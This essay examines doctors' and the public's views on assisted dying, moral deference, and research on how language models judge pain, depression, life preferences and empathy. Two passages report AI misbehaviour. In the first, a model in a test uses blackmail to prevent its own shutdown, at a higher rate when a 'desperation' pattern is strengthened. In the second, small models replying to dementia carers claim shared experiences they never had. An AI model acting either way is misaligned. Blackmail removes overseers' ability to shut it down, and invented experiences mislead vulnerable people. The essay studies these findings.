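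Both remain illegal in England and Wales. A bill to allow assisted dying ran out of time in Parliament earlier in 2026, after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). The Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced it again in June, and MPs rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. According to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*, the bill would have let adults whom doctors expected to die within six months ask for help to end their lives, if two doctors and a panel of experts agreed. Supporters can try again next year, but only with a new bill.

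The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, polled its members in February 2020 and received 28,986 responses, from about 19% of those it had emailed. BMA (2020) reports the answers by specialty. The table shows how many doctors supported or opposed letting doctors prescribe lethal drugs. The rest were undecided.

| Specialty | Number | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specialties | 26,357 | 48% | 41% |
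| Palliative medicine | 604 | 14% | 76% |
| Geriatric medicine | 725 | 36% | 52% |
| Clinical oncology | 205 | 40% | 50% |
| General practice | 9,525 | 43% | 46% |
| Intensive care | 423 | 59% | 30% |
| Emergency medicine | 755 | 62% | 29% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 184 | 66% | 26% |

Members with strong views were probably more likely to answer, but that could hardly produce such a large gap between palliative doctors and the rest.

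*Attitudes Toward Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Norwegian Palliative Care Physicians* (Fredheim, Gravdahl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. The survey received replies from 117 palliative doctors, 41% of those invited. Of the 117, 85% opposed legalising assisted suicide for terminally ill patients with a short time to live, compared with 50% of a general sample of 2,004 Norwegian doctors.

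The public supports assisted dying more than doctors do. Fredheim and colleagues put support among Norwegian doctors at about a third of the level in the general population. *Survey of doctors' opinions of the legalisation of physician assisted suicide* describes a 1998 Finnish survey in which 20% of doctors, 34% of nurses and 42% of the public supported assisted suicide for a patient with incurable cancer. Separate polls can be hard to compare because support depends on how the question is worded. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* reports an experiment in which different wording raised average agreement with assisted dying for chronic disease from 2.8 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. The British and Norwegian comparisons between doctors avoid this problem because the two groups in each comparison answered the same questions.

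Researchers have asked seriously ill people about assisted dying much less often. It became legal across Canada in June 2016, but when Hizo-Abes, Siegel and Schreier published their pilot survey, *Exploring attitudes toward physician-assisted death in patients with life-limiting illnesses* (2018), they knew of no other recent data on terminally ill patients' views.

Campaigners against assisted dying emphasise the differences in opinion between medical specialties. Care Not Killing's *BMA ‘assisted dying’ poll takeaways* argues that the closer a specialty is to the care of dying people, the less its doctors support changing the law. Palliative doctors, geriatricians and oncologists fit this pattern, but intensive care and emergency doctors also see many deaths, and most of them support a change. These doctors may have seen a different kind of dying, in which treatment failed and there were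 not weeks in which to make the patient comfortable.

### What palliative doctors may know

The most favourable explanation of palliative doctors' opposition to assisted dying is that they know what good care can do. They treat the symptoms that make people want to die, and they see whether the wish persists once the symptoms ease. A surgeon who watched her father die in pain may think nothing could have helped him. Of the 109 Norwegian doctors who gave reasons for opposing assisted dying, 74% said it was unnecessary because palliative care, where available, relieves symptoms effectively.

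Palliative doctors may also have learned that a patient who asks to die can want something else. *Attitudes of Acutely Ill Patients Towards Euthanasia in Hong Kong* describes interviews with six hospice patients with advanced cancer. To the researchers, the patients' wish for euthanasia seemed to be really about care, connectedness and respect. If many requests are like this, a doctor who simply grants them misunderstands her patients. Practice also seems to have changed some doctors' views. In the Norwegian survey, 34% of the palliative doctors said they had become more negative about assisted dying since they began working as doctors, and 12% said they had become more positive.

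In *Physicians' experiences with end-of-life decision-making*, a survey in seven countries, doctors with palliative training were more inclined than others to make decisions such as stopping life-sustaining treatment.

But interviews with six patients are very little evidence, and a researcher who hears a request to die as a request for respect may be wrong, as Saunders may have been about Mrs Hinson. Some bereaved relatives have also described suffering that no care seemed to relieve. Among the Norwegian doctors who opposed legalisation, 81% said it would breach professional ethics. This was their most common reason, and watching patients recover from pain can't show that it is true.

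### What they may be defending

The less favourable explanation is that palliative care attracts doctors who already oppose helping patients die. A young doctor who thinks it is always wrong has a good reason to choose a specialty devoted to the alternative, and one who disagrees may feel out of place there. Fredheim's group found no clear relationship between opposition and years of experience in palliative care, and all eight doctors with two years or less were opposed.

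The patients may be unrepresentative too. They have accepted palliative care, and those who want to die may not say so if they expect the doctor to refuse to help. Still, 64% of the Norwegian doctors said a patient had asked them for an assisted death.

Palliative care specialists also have a position to defend. Saunders saw pain relief as an answer to calls for euthanasia, and the European Association for Palliative Care still holds that assisted dying should not be part of palliative care. A doctor who has spent thirty years in this work may take a request to die as a judgement on that work.

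A Swedish survey that Fredheim and colleagues cite gives this explanation some support. In it, 38% of palliative care professionals overall opposed euthanasia, but 80% of the doctors did. The other staff care for the same dying patients, so contact with dying people can't by itself explain the doctors' views. Doctors know more about what drugs can achieve, but they would also have to prescribe or inject the lethal dose, and they may reasonably object to that whatever they think about suffering.

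### How to tell the explanations apart

Either experience or choice of specialty could explain the Norwegian answers. Of the 117 palliative doctors, 99 opposed assisted suicide, and 40 had become more negative about assisted dying during their careers. If none of those 40 were opposed at the start, as few as 59 of the 117 (50%) were, the same share as among Norwegian doctors in general. Experience could then account for the whole gap between the two groups. If all 40 were already opposed and only became firmer, at least 85% started out opposed, and the gap came from who chose the specialty.

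Researchers could settle this by asking medical students for their views before they choose a specialty and again ten years later. A better study would follow junior doctors whom a hospital assigns at random to a few months of palliative care. If their views changed, the work would be the cause, though they might have learned the new view from colleagues rather than patients.

A further study could test whether palliative doctors are better informed than doctors in other specialties. Researchers would ask both groups to predict how many patients who request an assisted death will still want one after a month of good care, then compare the predictions with the actual number. They could also ask palliative doctors whether they oppose assisted dying for patients whose suffering care has failed to relieve. Doctors who oppose it because they think care makes it unnecessary should be less opposed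 in these cases, but those who are defending a principle or a vocation should not.

Surveys suggest that doctors' opinions depend partly on where they work. Mroz, Dierickx and colleagues asked doctors on three continents what they would want if they had advanced cancer or Alzheimer's disease (*Physicians' preferences for their own end of life*, 2025). Over half preferred assisted dying, and their preferences seemed to depend partly on whether it was legal where they practised. Cancer is much the same disease from place to place, so the doctors had probably seen similar suffering. But the law may also follow opinion, since places where people favour assisted dying are more likely to legalise it.

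None of these studies could show whether assisted dying is wrong. A doctor who opposed it before she met a dying patient may still be right, but she can't cite her patients as the reason she came to oppose it.

### Do doctors act on what they have seen?

If years of caring for patients teach doctors how to die well, it should show in their own deaths. A 2011 essay by the physician Ken Murray popularised the belief that it does. He described a colleague with incurable cancer who chose comfort over chemotherapy.

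Doctors' stated wishes for their own deaths fit this belief. In *Do Unto Others* (Periyakoil, Neri and colleagues, 2014), 1,081 doctors at two Californian hospitals recorded their end-of-life wishes on a form, and 88.3% chose not to prolong their lives. In *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?*, a survey of 296 intensive care doctors, 88.5% said they would refuse resuscitation if terminally ill.

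The Californian form made it easy to refuse life-prolonging treatment in some circumstances. Doctors could choose to have their lives prolonged as long as possible within accepted medical standards, or to refuse this if the burdens of treatment outweighed the benefits, if they were almost certain to be permanently unconscious, or if they had an incurable and fatal illness. Nearly all the doctors were under 40 and finishing their training, so few can have been choosing for an illness they already had. Periyakoil and colleagues note that more than 80% of patients also say they want to avoid hospital and intensive treatment at the end of life, so the doctors' preferences may not be unusual.

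Records of actual deaths show much smaller differences between doctors and other people. Harvard Medical School's *How Doctors Die* describes a study by Joel Weissman and colleagues of the deaths of 2,396 doctors in four American states. *How U.S. Doctors Die* (Matlock, Yamashita and colleagues, 2016) used records of 9,947 doctors from across the United States. *End-of-Life Care Received by Physicians Compared With Nonphysicians* (Wunsch, Scales and colleagues, 2019) matched 2,507 doctors in Ontario with people of the same age and sex from similar neighbourhoods. The table gives the figures before any further adjustment.

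| Records | Died in hospital: doctors | Died in hospital: others | Intensive care in last six months: doctors | Intensive care in last six months: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US states | 27.9% | 32.0% | 25.8% | 27.6% |
| Whole United States | 25.3% | 25.9% | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Ontario | 43.4% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 19.1% |

Weissman's group also compared the doctors with lawyers, who have similar education and money. Doctors were less likely than lawyers to die in hospital (27.9% against 32.7%), but the two groups did not differ reliably on the other measures, such as surgery and intensive care. One member of the group called the findings "a form of doctor testimonial" for less aggressive care, but a difference of five percentage points is weak support for that claim.

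In the other two studies, doctors received more comfort care without giving up intensive treatment. Across the United States, 46.4% of doctors used hospice care in their last six months of life, compared with 43.2% of other people, and doctors also spent slightly longer in intensive care. In Ontario, doctors with cancer were more likely than others with cancer to die at home (37.6% against 28.6%), but also more likely to have chemotherapy in their last six months (37.9% against 29.8%).

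Matlock and colleagues suggest that hospitals may push everyone towards the same treatment, and that doctors fear death too. Age could also matter, since the doctors in their study died at 83 on average and many had trained before hospices were common. Another possible explanation is that the doctors changed their minds. Of the young Californian doctors, 64% agreed that patients might change their minds about "heroic" treatment once they were terminally ill. If the dying doctors did, they may have learned that a few more weeks were worth more than they had thought, rather than forgotten what their careers had taught them. Either way, the records suggest that healthy doctors are poor at predicting what they would choose.

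Some doctors would also choose differently for themselves than for a patient. In *Associations between physicians personal preferences for end of life decisions*, 11.6% of doctors thought euthanasia a good option for themselves but not for the patient. This could be a double standard, or they may trust their own wish to die more than their judgement of a patient's.

### Whose judgement deserves deference?

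If a legislator votes against assisted dying because a palliative doctor has told her how rarely pain resists treatment, she is relying on the doctor for facts, and few philosophers object to that. Philosophers worry instead about *pure* moral deference, in which she has the same facts as the doctor but adopts his moral conclusion because she thinks he is the better judge. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) cites Alison Hills, who argues that people who defer in this way may hold a true belief without understanding why it is true. The legislator might vote correctly on this bill but not know how to judge the next one.

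Others defend moral deference. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, points out that people take moral advice all the time. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* rejects the idea that everyone has equal access to moral truth. If some people judge better than others, long acquaintance with suffering might be one reason. But a legislator who wanted to defer to doctors with experience of death would still have to choose between palliative doctors and intensive care doctors, who mostly disagree.

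Some philosophers think a doctor should defer to the people who are suffering. Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, argue that people outside a marginalised group have a duty to defer to its members' moral testimony about their experience of being marginalised, unless something outweighs that duty. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, extends this duty to philosophers, who might think their job requires them to stay critical. If dying people count as marginalised, a doctor should normally believe a patient who says that the way his ward treats him is degrading.

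A man who wants to die knows better than anyone what he is asking for, which gives him a strong claim about his own case. His knowledge is less help in judging the law on assisted dying, because dying people disagree with one another and the law also affects people who don't want to use it. He doesn't know whether it would lead a woman in the next bed to ask for death because she feels she is a burden. An experienced nurse may have a better idea, though she too would be generalising from the patients she has met.

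Pearlman and Williams also distinguish deferring in belief from deferring in action. The Norwegian doctors' views on legalisation did not always match what they were willing to do. Some who opposed it would still be willing to help a patient die if it became legal, while some who supported it would not. Almost all (96%) wanted doctors to have the right to refuse. A doctor can therefore accept a patient's judgement that his life has become unbearable without agreeing to end it.

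A patient is better placed to say what he is going through and what he wants, and a palliative doctor to say what treatment can still change. But neither suffering nor long experience of listening to sufferers gives someone a general claim to be believed about what ought to be done. If the patient and doctor have told each other what they know and still disagree about whether the law should let him die, neither has shown special authority to settle the question.

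## How well do language models judge and respond to suffering?

Researchers can test language models much as they test clinicians. They give a model the transcript of an interview, ask how bad the speaker's symptoms are, and compare its answer with the speaker's own. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, did this with 1,437 people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. The responders had recorded themselves answering interview questions and rated their own symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder on a questionnaire.

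Two human experts also read 187 of the transcripts and estimated the scores. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the speakers' own scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached 0.59, and Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that anyone can download, reached 0.53. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.96), so they seem to have shared a way of reading the transcripts that didn't match how the speakers rated themselves. They also couldn't see the speakers' faces or ask questions, as a clinician normally can.

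GPT-5's estimates also slightly improved predictions of how people would rate their symptoms about a year later, even after accounting for their current ratings. The transcripts may have contained something the questionnaire missed, or two imperfect measures may simply predict better than one. The explanations behind such estimates are less reliable than they look. Three graduate students checked 359 claims in a model's explanations and judged 11% of its inferences to be wrong.

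### Same interview, different threshold

A correlation shows whether a rater puts people in the right order, but not whether the rater scores everyone ten points too low. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, looked for this kind of error by combining 11 downloadable models with different instructions and scoring rules to make 880 automatic raters. Each rated the same 189 interviews for depression. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%.

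Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were about equally good at ranking people. Suppose they screen 100 people, 30 of whom report enough symptoms to count as possibly depressed. In a typical set-up, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one. The formulas used earlier for the trusting and sceptical nurses give sensitivities of 1.3 for Qwen and 1.2 for Mistral, but thresholds of +0.6 and −1.2, which are further apart than the two nurses' thresholds.

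Trivial details could also shift the threshold. In some set-ups the model answered with a letter from A to D. Reversing the scale, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

A program's cut-off is easy to reset. Lin took programs that already ranked people reasonably well and used 40 people's own answers to adjust each one's cut-off. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two of them would disagree about a person fell from 40% to 20%. At that rate, one person in five would still get a result that depends on which of two programs the clinic uses. Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B are small models from 2024 or earlier, but size alone may not solve the problem, because larger models in the study ranked people better without being better calibrated.

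The most recent evidence on pain concerns fairness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, on written cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. Pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point out of ten, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is an improvement on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which treated groups differently in an earlier study of such cases, and compares well with the clinicians who judged women's or Black patients' pain to be milder in similar experiments. The results for opioids were less precise, so some bias is still possible.

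The models differed much more from one another. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Nobody can tell which models were right, because the cases were written for testing and had no real patients to report their pain. The test checked only for fairness, so a model that underestimated everyone's pain by three points would have passed.

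Models may be most useful alongside a person who was in the room. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (Shi, Balazia and colleagues, 2026) studied 107 conversations between psychiatric patients and interviewers. The interviewers judged how the patient had experienced the conversation, and small programs trained for the task, not chatbots, estimated the same thing from the transcript. The average of the two came closer to the patients' own reports than either did alone, which suggests that the transcript and the interviewer's impression contain partly different information.

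### Predicting what people would choose

Relatives who predict a patient's treatment choices are right about 68% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports about 70% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on choices that involved trade-offs between survival, health and cost. But the 50 "patients" were simulated from the answers of real people who had had cancer, and simulated patients are probably more consistent than frightened real ones. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a later study, points out that the 70% came from people with similar preferences, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 can tell one patient's wishes from another's.

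Other programs have done as well or better with real people. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, programs that were not language models predicted whether people would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than their partners did. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that learns what a person values and suggests treatment choices. The university says an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the people who most need such a system can no longer say whether they agree with its suggestions.

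The best test of a recent model compared its choices between whole lives with people's choices. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, had about 3,000 Americans read pairs of invented life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships, income and death. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, chose between the same pairs. No results had been published yet, so it could not have learned the answers from them. The table converts the paper's correlations to rates of agreement, assuming that people chose each story about half the time.

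| Who made the second choice | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Another American | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice between two stories better than another stranger's choice did, partly because its choices were more consistent than a person's. Its accuracy was fairly close to the highest possible, given how inconsistent people's own choices are. Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimate that it picked the story most people truly preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs. Older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, did worse.

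This is good evidence that a model can learn a general pattern in what people want. It is much weaker evidence that a model can predict what an individual wants, because on average about a fifth of people truly preferred the less popular life. The researchers told GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex and family situation, and then also the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk, money and long life. Neither improved its predictions much, so a nurse still has to ask her patient whether he shares the minority's preference.

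The version that reasoned first also valued a longer life, relative to income, more than twice as highly as people did. Doctors made a similar mistake about patients considering chemotherapy. The version that answered at once was closer to people's own trade-off, so more reasoning isn't always better.

Like the young doctors who filled in forms about their own deaths, the participants were choosing between lives they hadn't lived, so even a perfect prediction of their choices would not show which life would have felt better.

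### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Models have made larger errors about people in poorer countries. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used a survey in which 64,000 people in 64 countries rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. The researchers gave four models facts about each person, such as income, health, employment and country, and asked them to predict that person's rating. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, and Gemma 3 27B from 2025.

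On average, the models' guesses were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple statistical formula. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers fitted the formula to other people's answers in the same survey, while the models relied mostly on what they had learned beforehand. But some of the models' errors were systematic. After adjustment for people's circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, depending on the country. The models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point. They underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

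The models also treated income as if it mattered about equally everywhere, although it affects satisfaction more in poorer countries. They generally gave too little weight to how free people felt and, except for Claude, too much to education.

All the methods made their largest errors with people who rated their lives at 4 or below. Some of this is regression to the mean, as with doctors' ratings of severe pain, but the problem was worse for the models than for the formula. A government that used such a model instead of a survey would tend to overlook the people who most need its attention.

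Giving a model research findings from underrepresented places reduced the errors but did not remove them. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4's success with the life stories suggests that models have become good at weighing income against other things, but every participant in that study lived in the United States, where models are likely to make the fewest errors.

### Replies that sound compassionate

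Chatbots have done very well in studies of written sympathy. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from people and from a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Across four experiments, 556 participants read a human reply and a GPT-4 reply to each account, rated how compassionate each was, and said which was better.

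In all four experiments, participants preferred GPT-4's replies and rated them as more compassionate than the human replies. The human replies in the last two experiments came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants favored GPT-4's replies even when they knew which ones it had written.

Only five volunteers took part, and they may have been at a disadvantage. They normally help people by telephone, where they can ask a question, wait, and change their approach if the caller goes quiet. In the experiment, they had to write a single reply to a stranger's paragraph. GPT-4's written replies were better received, but this doesn't show that it would handle a crisis call better.

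The ratings also don't show whether GPT-4 understood anyone. The judges were bystanders, and the last experiment's questionnaire treated paraphrasing the experience as a sign of understanding, so a reply could score well by repeating what the writer said in warmer words. The writers had not separately recorded any feelings they left out of their accounts, so nobody could check whether a reply had picked up on them.

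Experiments with labels show more clearly that such ratings depend on more than the text. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one by Rubin's group in which an AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathetic. The more they suspected that the "human" writer had used AI for editing, the less empathetic they found the reply. The label changes what the reader believes about the writer, such as whether somebody spent time on her and cared how she was, but not how much understanding the words contain.

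*The AI Empathy Paradox*, by Wenger and colleagues, reports four studies in which participants chose whether to get a reply from a person or from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the replies they got from ChatGPT more highly than those they got from a person. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to find that their father had just died. In the fourth, they wrote about their own lives. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so ChatGPT's ratings may be higher partly because those who often picked it may have been readier to like it.

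*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds the same pattern across studies. People rate AI-written text as more empathetic than human-written text, but rate it lower when they think AI wrote it. They still prefer empathy from humans, sometimes even if they have to wait for it.

Ratings by the person with the problem are better evidence, but feeling understood is still different from being understood, as the study of new mothers showed. Feeling understood can still be very valuable, since someone who feels heard may say more.

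It is less clear how long the comfort lasts, or whether it extends to severe suffering. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) acknowledge that their experiments on emotional support from AI covered minor everyday troubles and measured the effects immediately afterwards. A single kind message after a bad day is very different from the weeks a hospice nurse may spend with a dying patient. Models from 2024 were already better than trained volunteers at writing such messages, so more tests of single messages will probably add little. Researchers could learn more by following people with serious illnesses over months.

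### Claiming to have been there

A chatbot that tries to sound like a fellow sufferer may claim experiences it has not had. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this using posts by people who look after relatives with dementia. The posts came from two online forums, Reddit's r/Alzheimers and the Alzheimer's Association's ALZConnected. The researchers had three models reply to them as a peer would, and compared these replies with those that people on the forums had written.

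The researchers first read 1,000 of the human replies and sorted the personal stories in them into seven types. Some replies contained more than one type.

| Type of story | Share of replies | What the carer tells |
|---|---|---|
| Care navigation | 25.7% | What she learned from dealing with doctors, insurers or care homes |
| Grief and emotional survival | 19.3% | How she mourned a parent who was still alive |
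| Advice through experience | 18.2% | What she tried at home and whether it worked |
| Shared experience | 16.0% | That something similar happened to her |
| Normalisation and identity repair | 6.6% | That she felt guilty or angry too, and had not failed |
| Boundary-setting | 5.8% | How she realised that she couldn't do it all alone |
| Warning | 4.7% | What went wrong, so that others can avoid it |

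The most common type is practical knowledge. One carer, for example, had learned to ask a care home about staffing, medication and how it handles changes in behaviour. Peer support workers are supposed to add this kind of knowledge, and a relative choosing a home could use it immediately.

An automated count of word types showed large differences between the carers' replies and the AI models'. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the carers' replies, compared with 1.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's, 0.9% of MedGemma 1.5 4B's and 0.2% of GPT-4o mini's. Words about the past made up 3.5% of the carers' replies and between 1.2% and 1.7% of the models'. The models used "you" twice as often as the carers, and anxiety-related words about four times as often. The models told the reader how she must be feeling, while the carers were more likely to describe their own experiences.

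Those gaps aren't faults in themselves. GPT-4o mini has never looked after anyone, so it would have had to make up stories to match the number the carers wrote. It usually wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings", which is true and may be comforting, but its advice was often vague. One carer warned that after her family turned off the stove, her mother found another way to use it, whereas a model would typically acknowledge that safety was a worry. A model could pass on that detail without pretending the experience was its own.

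Llama most often pretended to have had similar experiences. It sometimes wrote "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". In some replies it also wrote that many caregivers "have shared with me", a subtler invention because it claims the position of an experienced nurse or support worker in whom real people have confided.

Goel and colleagues don't report how often these inventions occurred, and asking a model to sound like a peer encourages them. All three models were also small. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and MedGemma 1.5, though newer, is the smallest of the three. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a leading model would do the same, particularly without such an instruction. GPT-4o mini had the same instruction and generally made no such claims, which suggests that invention is avoidable.

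Goel and colleagues recommend that a chatbot say where its knowledge of carers comes from, help people find real carers' stories, and direct them to human peers when they need shared experience. They didn't ask any carers how they felt about the models' replies, and some might not mind a comforting white lie. But carers also use one another's stories as evidence. A woman who reads "I've been there too" before advice about mealtimes has reason to think somebody tried it and it helped.

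## Is training a language model like a career of listening?

Nurses, hospice workers and oral historians suggest an argument about language models, the *argument from precedent*:

1. These professionals know about suffering they have not undergone.
2. They know about it through other people's accounts.
3. Language models take in far more such accounts than any professional does.
4. So language models can know about suffering too.

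The first premise is true for some kinds of knowledge and doubtful for others. Clinicians know how an illness usually goes, but they often misjudge how much pain a particular patient is in, and philosophers disagree about whether they know what having the illness is like. The conclusion has the same limits, because if an oncologist doesn't know what bone cancer feels like, her example can't show that a model does.

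The second premise is only partly true. Clinicians also examine bodies and watch faces. Oral historians depend much more on accounts, but even they had been hungry, tired and afraid before they interviewed anyone. Nobody in these professions learned about suffering from accounts alone, so none of them is a precedent for a learner that does.

The third premise is true but less useful than it looks. Clinicians who have seen more pain do not reliably judge it better, and in some studies the most experienced underestimated it most. Asking the patient seems to help more than having met a thousand others. If exposure does so little for doctors, the number of accounts a model is trained on is a weak reason to expect much of the model, although training may extract more from a million accounts than a busy doctor would.

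A young nurse who has never lost anyone may still know a good deal about grief. The argument therefore answers one objection, that a model can know nothing about grief because it has never grieved. Whether text alone is enough depends on how much of the nurse's knowledge came from things that text leaves out.

### What models and listeners have in common

A widow may know one bereavement, while a hospice nurse has seen hundreds, and a model's training data includes accounts by people the nurse will never meet. But Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. The errors models made about life satisfaction in poorer countries fit this pattern. A nurse can also mistake an unusual patient for a typical one,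 but she may notice her mistake because he is in front of her.

Language models and listeners can both talk fluently about ordeals they haven't been through. In listeners, this fluency is part of interactional expertise. It is poor evidence of accuracy in either case, since readers couldn't tell prisoners' real last words from imagined ones that were much grimmer.

Both also depend on what sufferers chose to say and how other people recorded it. Doctors in cancer trials left out many of the side effects their patients reported. A model that learns from trial reports and drug labels therefore learns the doctors' version, as a medical student does. Patients' online posts can correct this, but they are biased too, because a woman whose IUD hurt badly has more reason to write about it than one who felt little pain. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*,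 adds that people on the fringes of society are often the most active online. The frequency of a claim online is therefore an unreliable guide to how many people accept it.

### What a written account leaves out

The table compares what each learner has to work with. For models it covers only pretraining, before they have talked to anyone.

| | Clinicians | Oral historians | Models in pretraining |
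|---|---|---|---|
| Their own pain, loss and fear | Yes | Yes | No |
| The speaker's face, voice and silences | Yes | Yes, and they can replay them | Only as someone described them |
| A chance to ask questions | Yes, but often briefly | Yes, sometimes for hours | No |
| Correction by the sufferer | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| What happened next | Sometimes | Often | Only if somebody wrote it down |
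| Responsibility for mistakes | To patients, employers and courts | To speakers and other scholars | No |

Pretraining corrects a model, but only by comparing its predictions with the next word the author wrote. If a frightened man wrote that he was fine, training makes the model more likely to predict "fine."

The lack of a body is the hardest of these differences to make up for. Clinicians can use their own pain as a rough guide, and medical students rated someone else's pain higher after rating their own worst pain. The nearest human precedent for a model is probably a person born unable to feel pain, though even such a person has presumably been tired, lonely and afraid. People with this condition tended to underestimate pain that a victim didn't show.

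Conversation with users can't give a model the first-hand experience that a body would. Images and audio would add the sight of a burned hand and the sound of a scream, but the model would still be observing someone else's pain. Feedback on outcomes could teach it how much burns usually hurt, but wouldn't give it any pain of its own to compare them with.

### Does text carry enough?

Some of the best evidence that text can make up for part of this comes from studying a model's internals. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that predicting what a person will write or do next often requires working out what that person feels. A frustrated customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one. A model trained to predict text should therefore learn to represent emotions, even if nobody deliberately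 taught it about them.

The Anthropic researchers tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, so they could average the activity for, say, the grief stories and subtract the average for all the emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern that marks one emotion.

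These patterns also appeared in text where nobody named a feeling. The sadness pattern was active when a user wrote that a dog had died that morning and asked what to do with its things. The researchers also varied only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the emotion patterns changed as it went from safe to dangerous.

The patterns influence what the model does. In one test, a model could use blackmail to prevent its own shutdown, and strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*).

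This is good evidence that a model can learn from text what provokes an emotion and how people act under it, and can apply this to a new person. It is much weaker evidence that the model knows what the emotion is like. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the model has no racing heart or hormones, and they take no position on whether it experiences anything. In Cath's terms, a learner with no experiences can have only bronze-grade knowledge, because it has nothing of its own to relate the description to. If a model did feel something when the pattern for desperation was active, it might have material for the silver grade, but the experiments can't show whether it feels anything.

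Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that these patterns affect behaviour but thinks a language model would need three more things to have an emotional character of its own: a body whose regulation gives it something at stake, continuity over time so that emotional episodes add up to a history, and a model of itself that ties that history to lasting values. A nurse who once missed a patient's pain has all three, and the memory may change how she treats the next patient. But these are conditions for character, not for knowledge, so a system could judge accurately how frightened a patient is without meeting any of them.

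### Faces, questions and corrections

Images and sound could do more to make up for missing faces and voices. Dori Laub's witness spoke about Auschwitz almost in a whisper until she came to the revolt, and a plain transcript would lose the change in her voice. Farrell and colleagues note that some large models already learn from audio, images and video much as others learn from text. A model trained on recordings could learn that survivors often fall silent at certain points. It would still have to guess why a particular woman had stopped talking, whereas an interviewer could wait or ask her.

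Asking matters because an account often depends on who is listening. *Empath* (2026) analyses conversations in which Black people texted a crisis line about grief. The texters' distress persisted but moved gradually towards hope, their recoveries followed different courses, and they and the volunteers had distinct emotional roles. The study concludes that crisis support is a dynamic process between two people. A model's training data could include the questions that volunteers asked in such conversations, but not the answers that different questions would have brought out.

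Once people are using a model, it can ask them questions and they can correct it. Conversation narrows this difference most, though the correction may not last. Collins noted that the ChatGPT of 2023 kept nothing from a conversation after it ended. Some chatbots now store notes about a user, but a correction changes the model itself only if the developer later trains it on that conversation. By contrast, a nurse whose patient tells her that he is bored, not frightened, may remember it with her next patient.

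### What people learn by talking to one another

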